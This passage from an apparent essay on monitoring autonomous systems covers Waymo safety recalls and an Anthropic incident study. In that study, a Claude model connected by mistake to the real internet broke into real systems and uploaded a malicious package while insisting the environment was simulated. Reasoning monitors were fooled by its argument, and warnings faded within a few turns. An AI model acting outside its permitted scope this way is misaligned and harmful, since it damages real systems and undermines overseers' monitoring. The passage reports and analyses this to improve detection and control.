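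According to the report, the vehicle may have entered the construction zone because its software failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A better detector of unfamiliar scenes might help with the first problem, but it would not help with the second if the software had already detected the zone and planned a path into it anyway.

Another recall is a clearer example of detection without an adequate response. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo's interim remedy in effect narrowed the operational design domain by keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding.

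Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car *may* be in one. Slowing down has little downside, so it makes sense to do it before the car is certain. Waymo also made more remote assistance available to cars that enter a zone. All the affected cars had the update by 29 June.

The problem returned in the autumn, with eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Starting 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its motorways. A spokesman for the state's motor vehicle department cited "recurring incursions" into zones where construction workers were present (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo also suspended motorway driving elsewhere.

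Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these 11 incidents. A monitor that counted only collisions would have recorded no events, even though the regulator saw imminent danger. Counting entries into closed lanes would have given an earlier warning.

Of the 13 entries into closed lanes in spring, 12 happened on two days, presumably because cars with the same software met the same closures. An operator therefore cannot treat the cars in a fleet as independent tests. But a report from the first car to enter a closed lane could keep the others out.

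Neither recall report mentions a separate anomaly detector, so these incidents are not a test of the methods described above.

### A model that explained away the evidence

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published an assessment of incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite receiving a great deal of evidence that it was connected to the real internet.

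To test whether the model could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the output of each command from the incident, without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. In 72% it attributed the outputs to the simulation, and in the rest it ignored the question.

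These two figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic asked the copies a direct question, while the original model was working on its task. In another test, which avoids much of this difficulty, Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model each time whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model decided to upload a malicious software package to a public repository, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. Fewer than 200 actions later, the share fell to about 15%.

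For the cart and the lander, a record of earlier steps generally helped a detector. Here the record included the model's own earlier conclusion that everything was simulated, and looking at each output alone, as a static detector does, worked better. However, the 79% is only a detection rate, and a useful alarm would also need to raise few false alarms in exercises that really are simulated.

A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can make the same mistake as the agent. Anthropic found that its new monitors for reviewing the model's written reasoning after a run would have missed this incident, because they accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated.

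Recognising the situation was also not enough to change what the model did. At one point in the record, Anthropic edited the preceding output to make it more obvious that the internet was real. The share of replies acknowledging that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model continued to act outside the exercise about 45% of the time. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, although in 22% of those trials it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

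The effect of a warning also faded quickly. A reminder of which systems were part of the exercise stopped the model in 90% of trials when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. An alarm that only adds a message to the agent's input may therefore have little effect after a few more steps. A separate system that blocks the action does not depend on how the agent responds, and Anthropic reports that its new live blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents.
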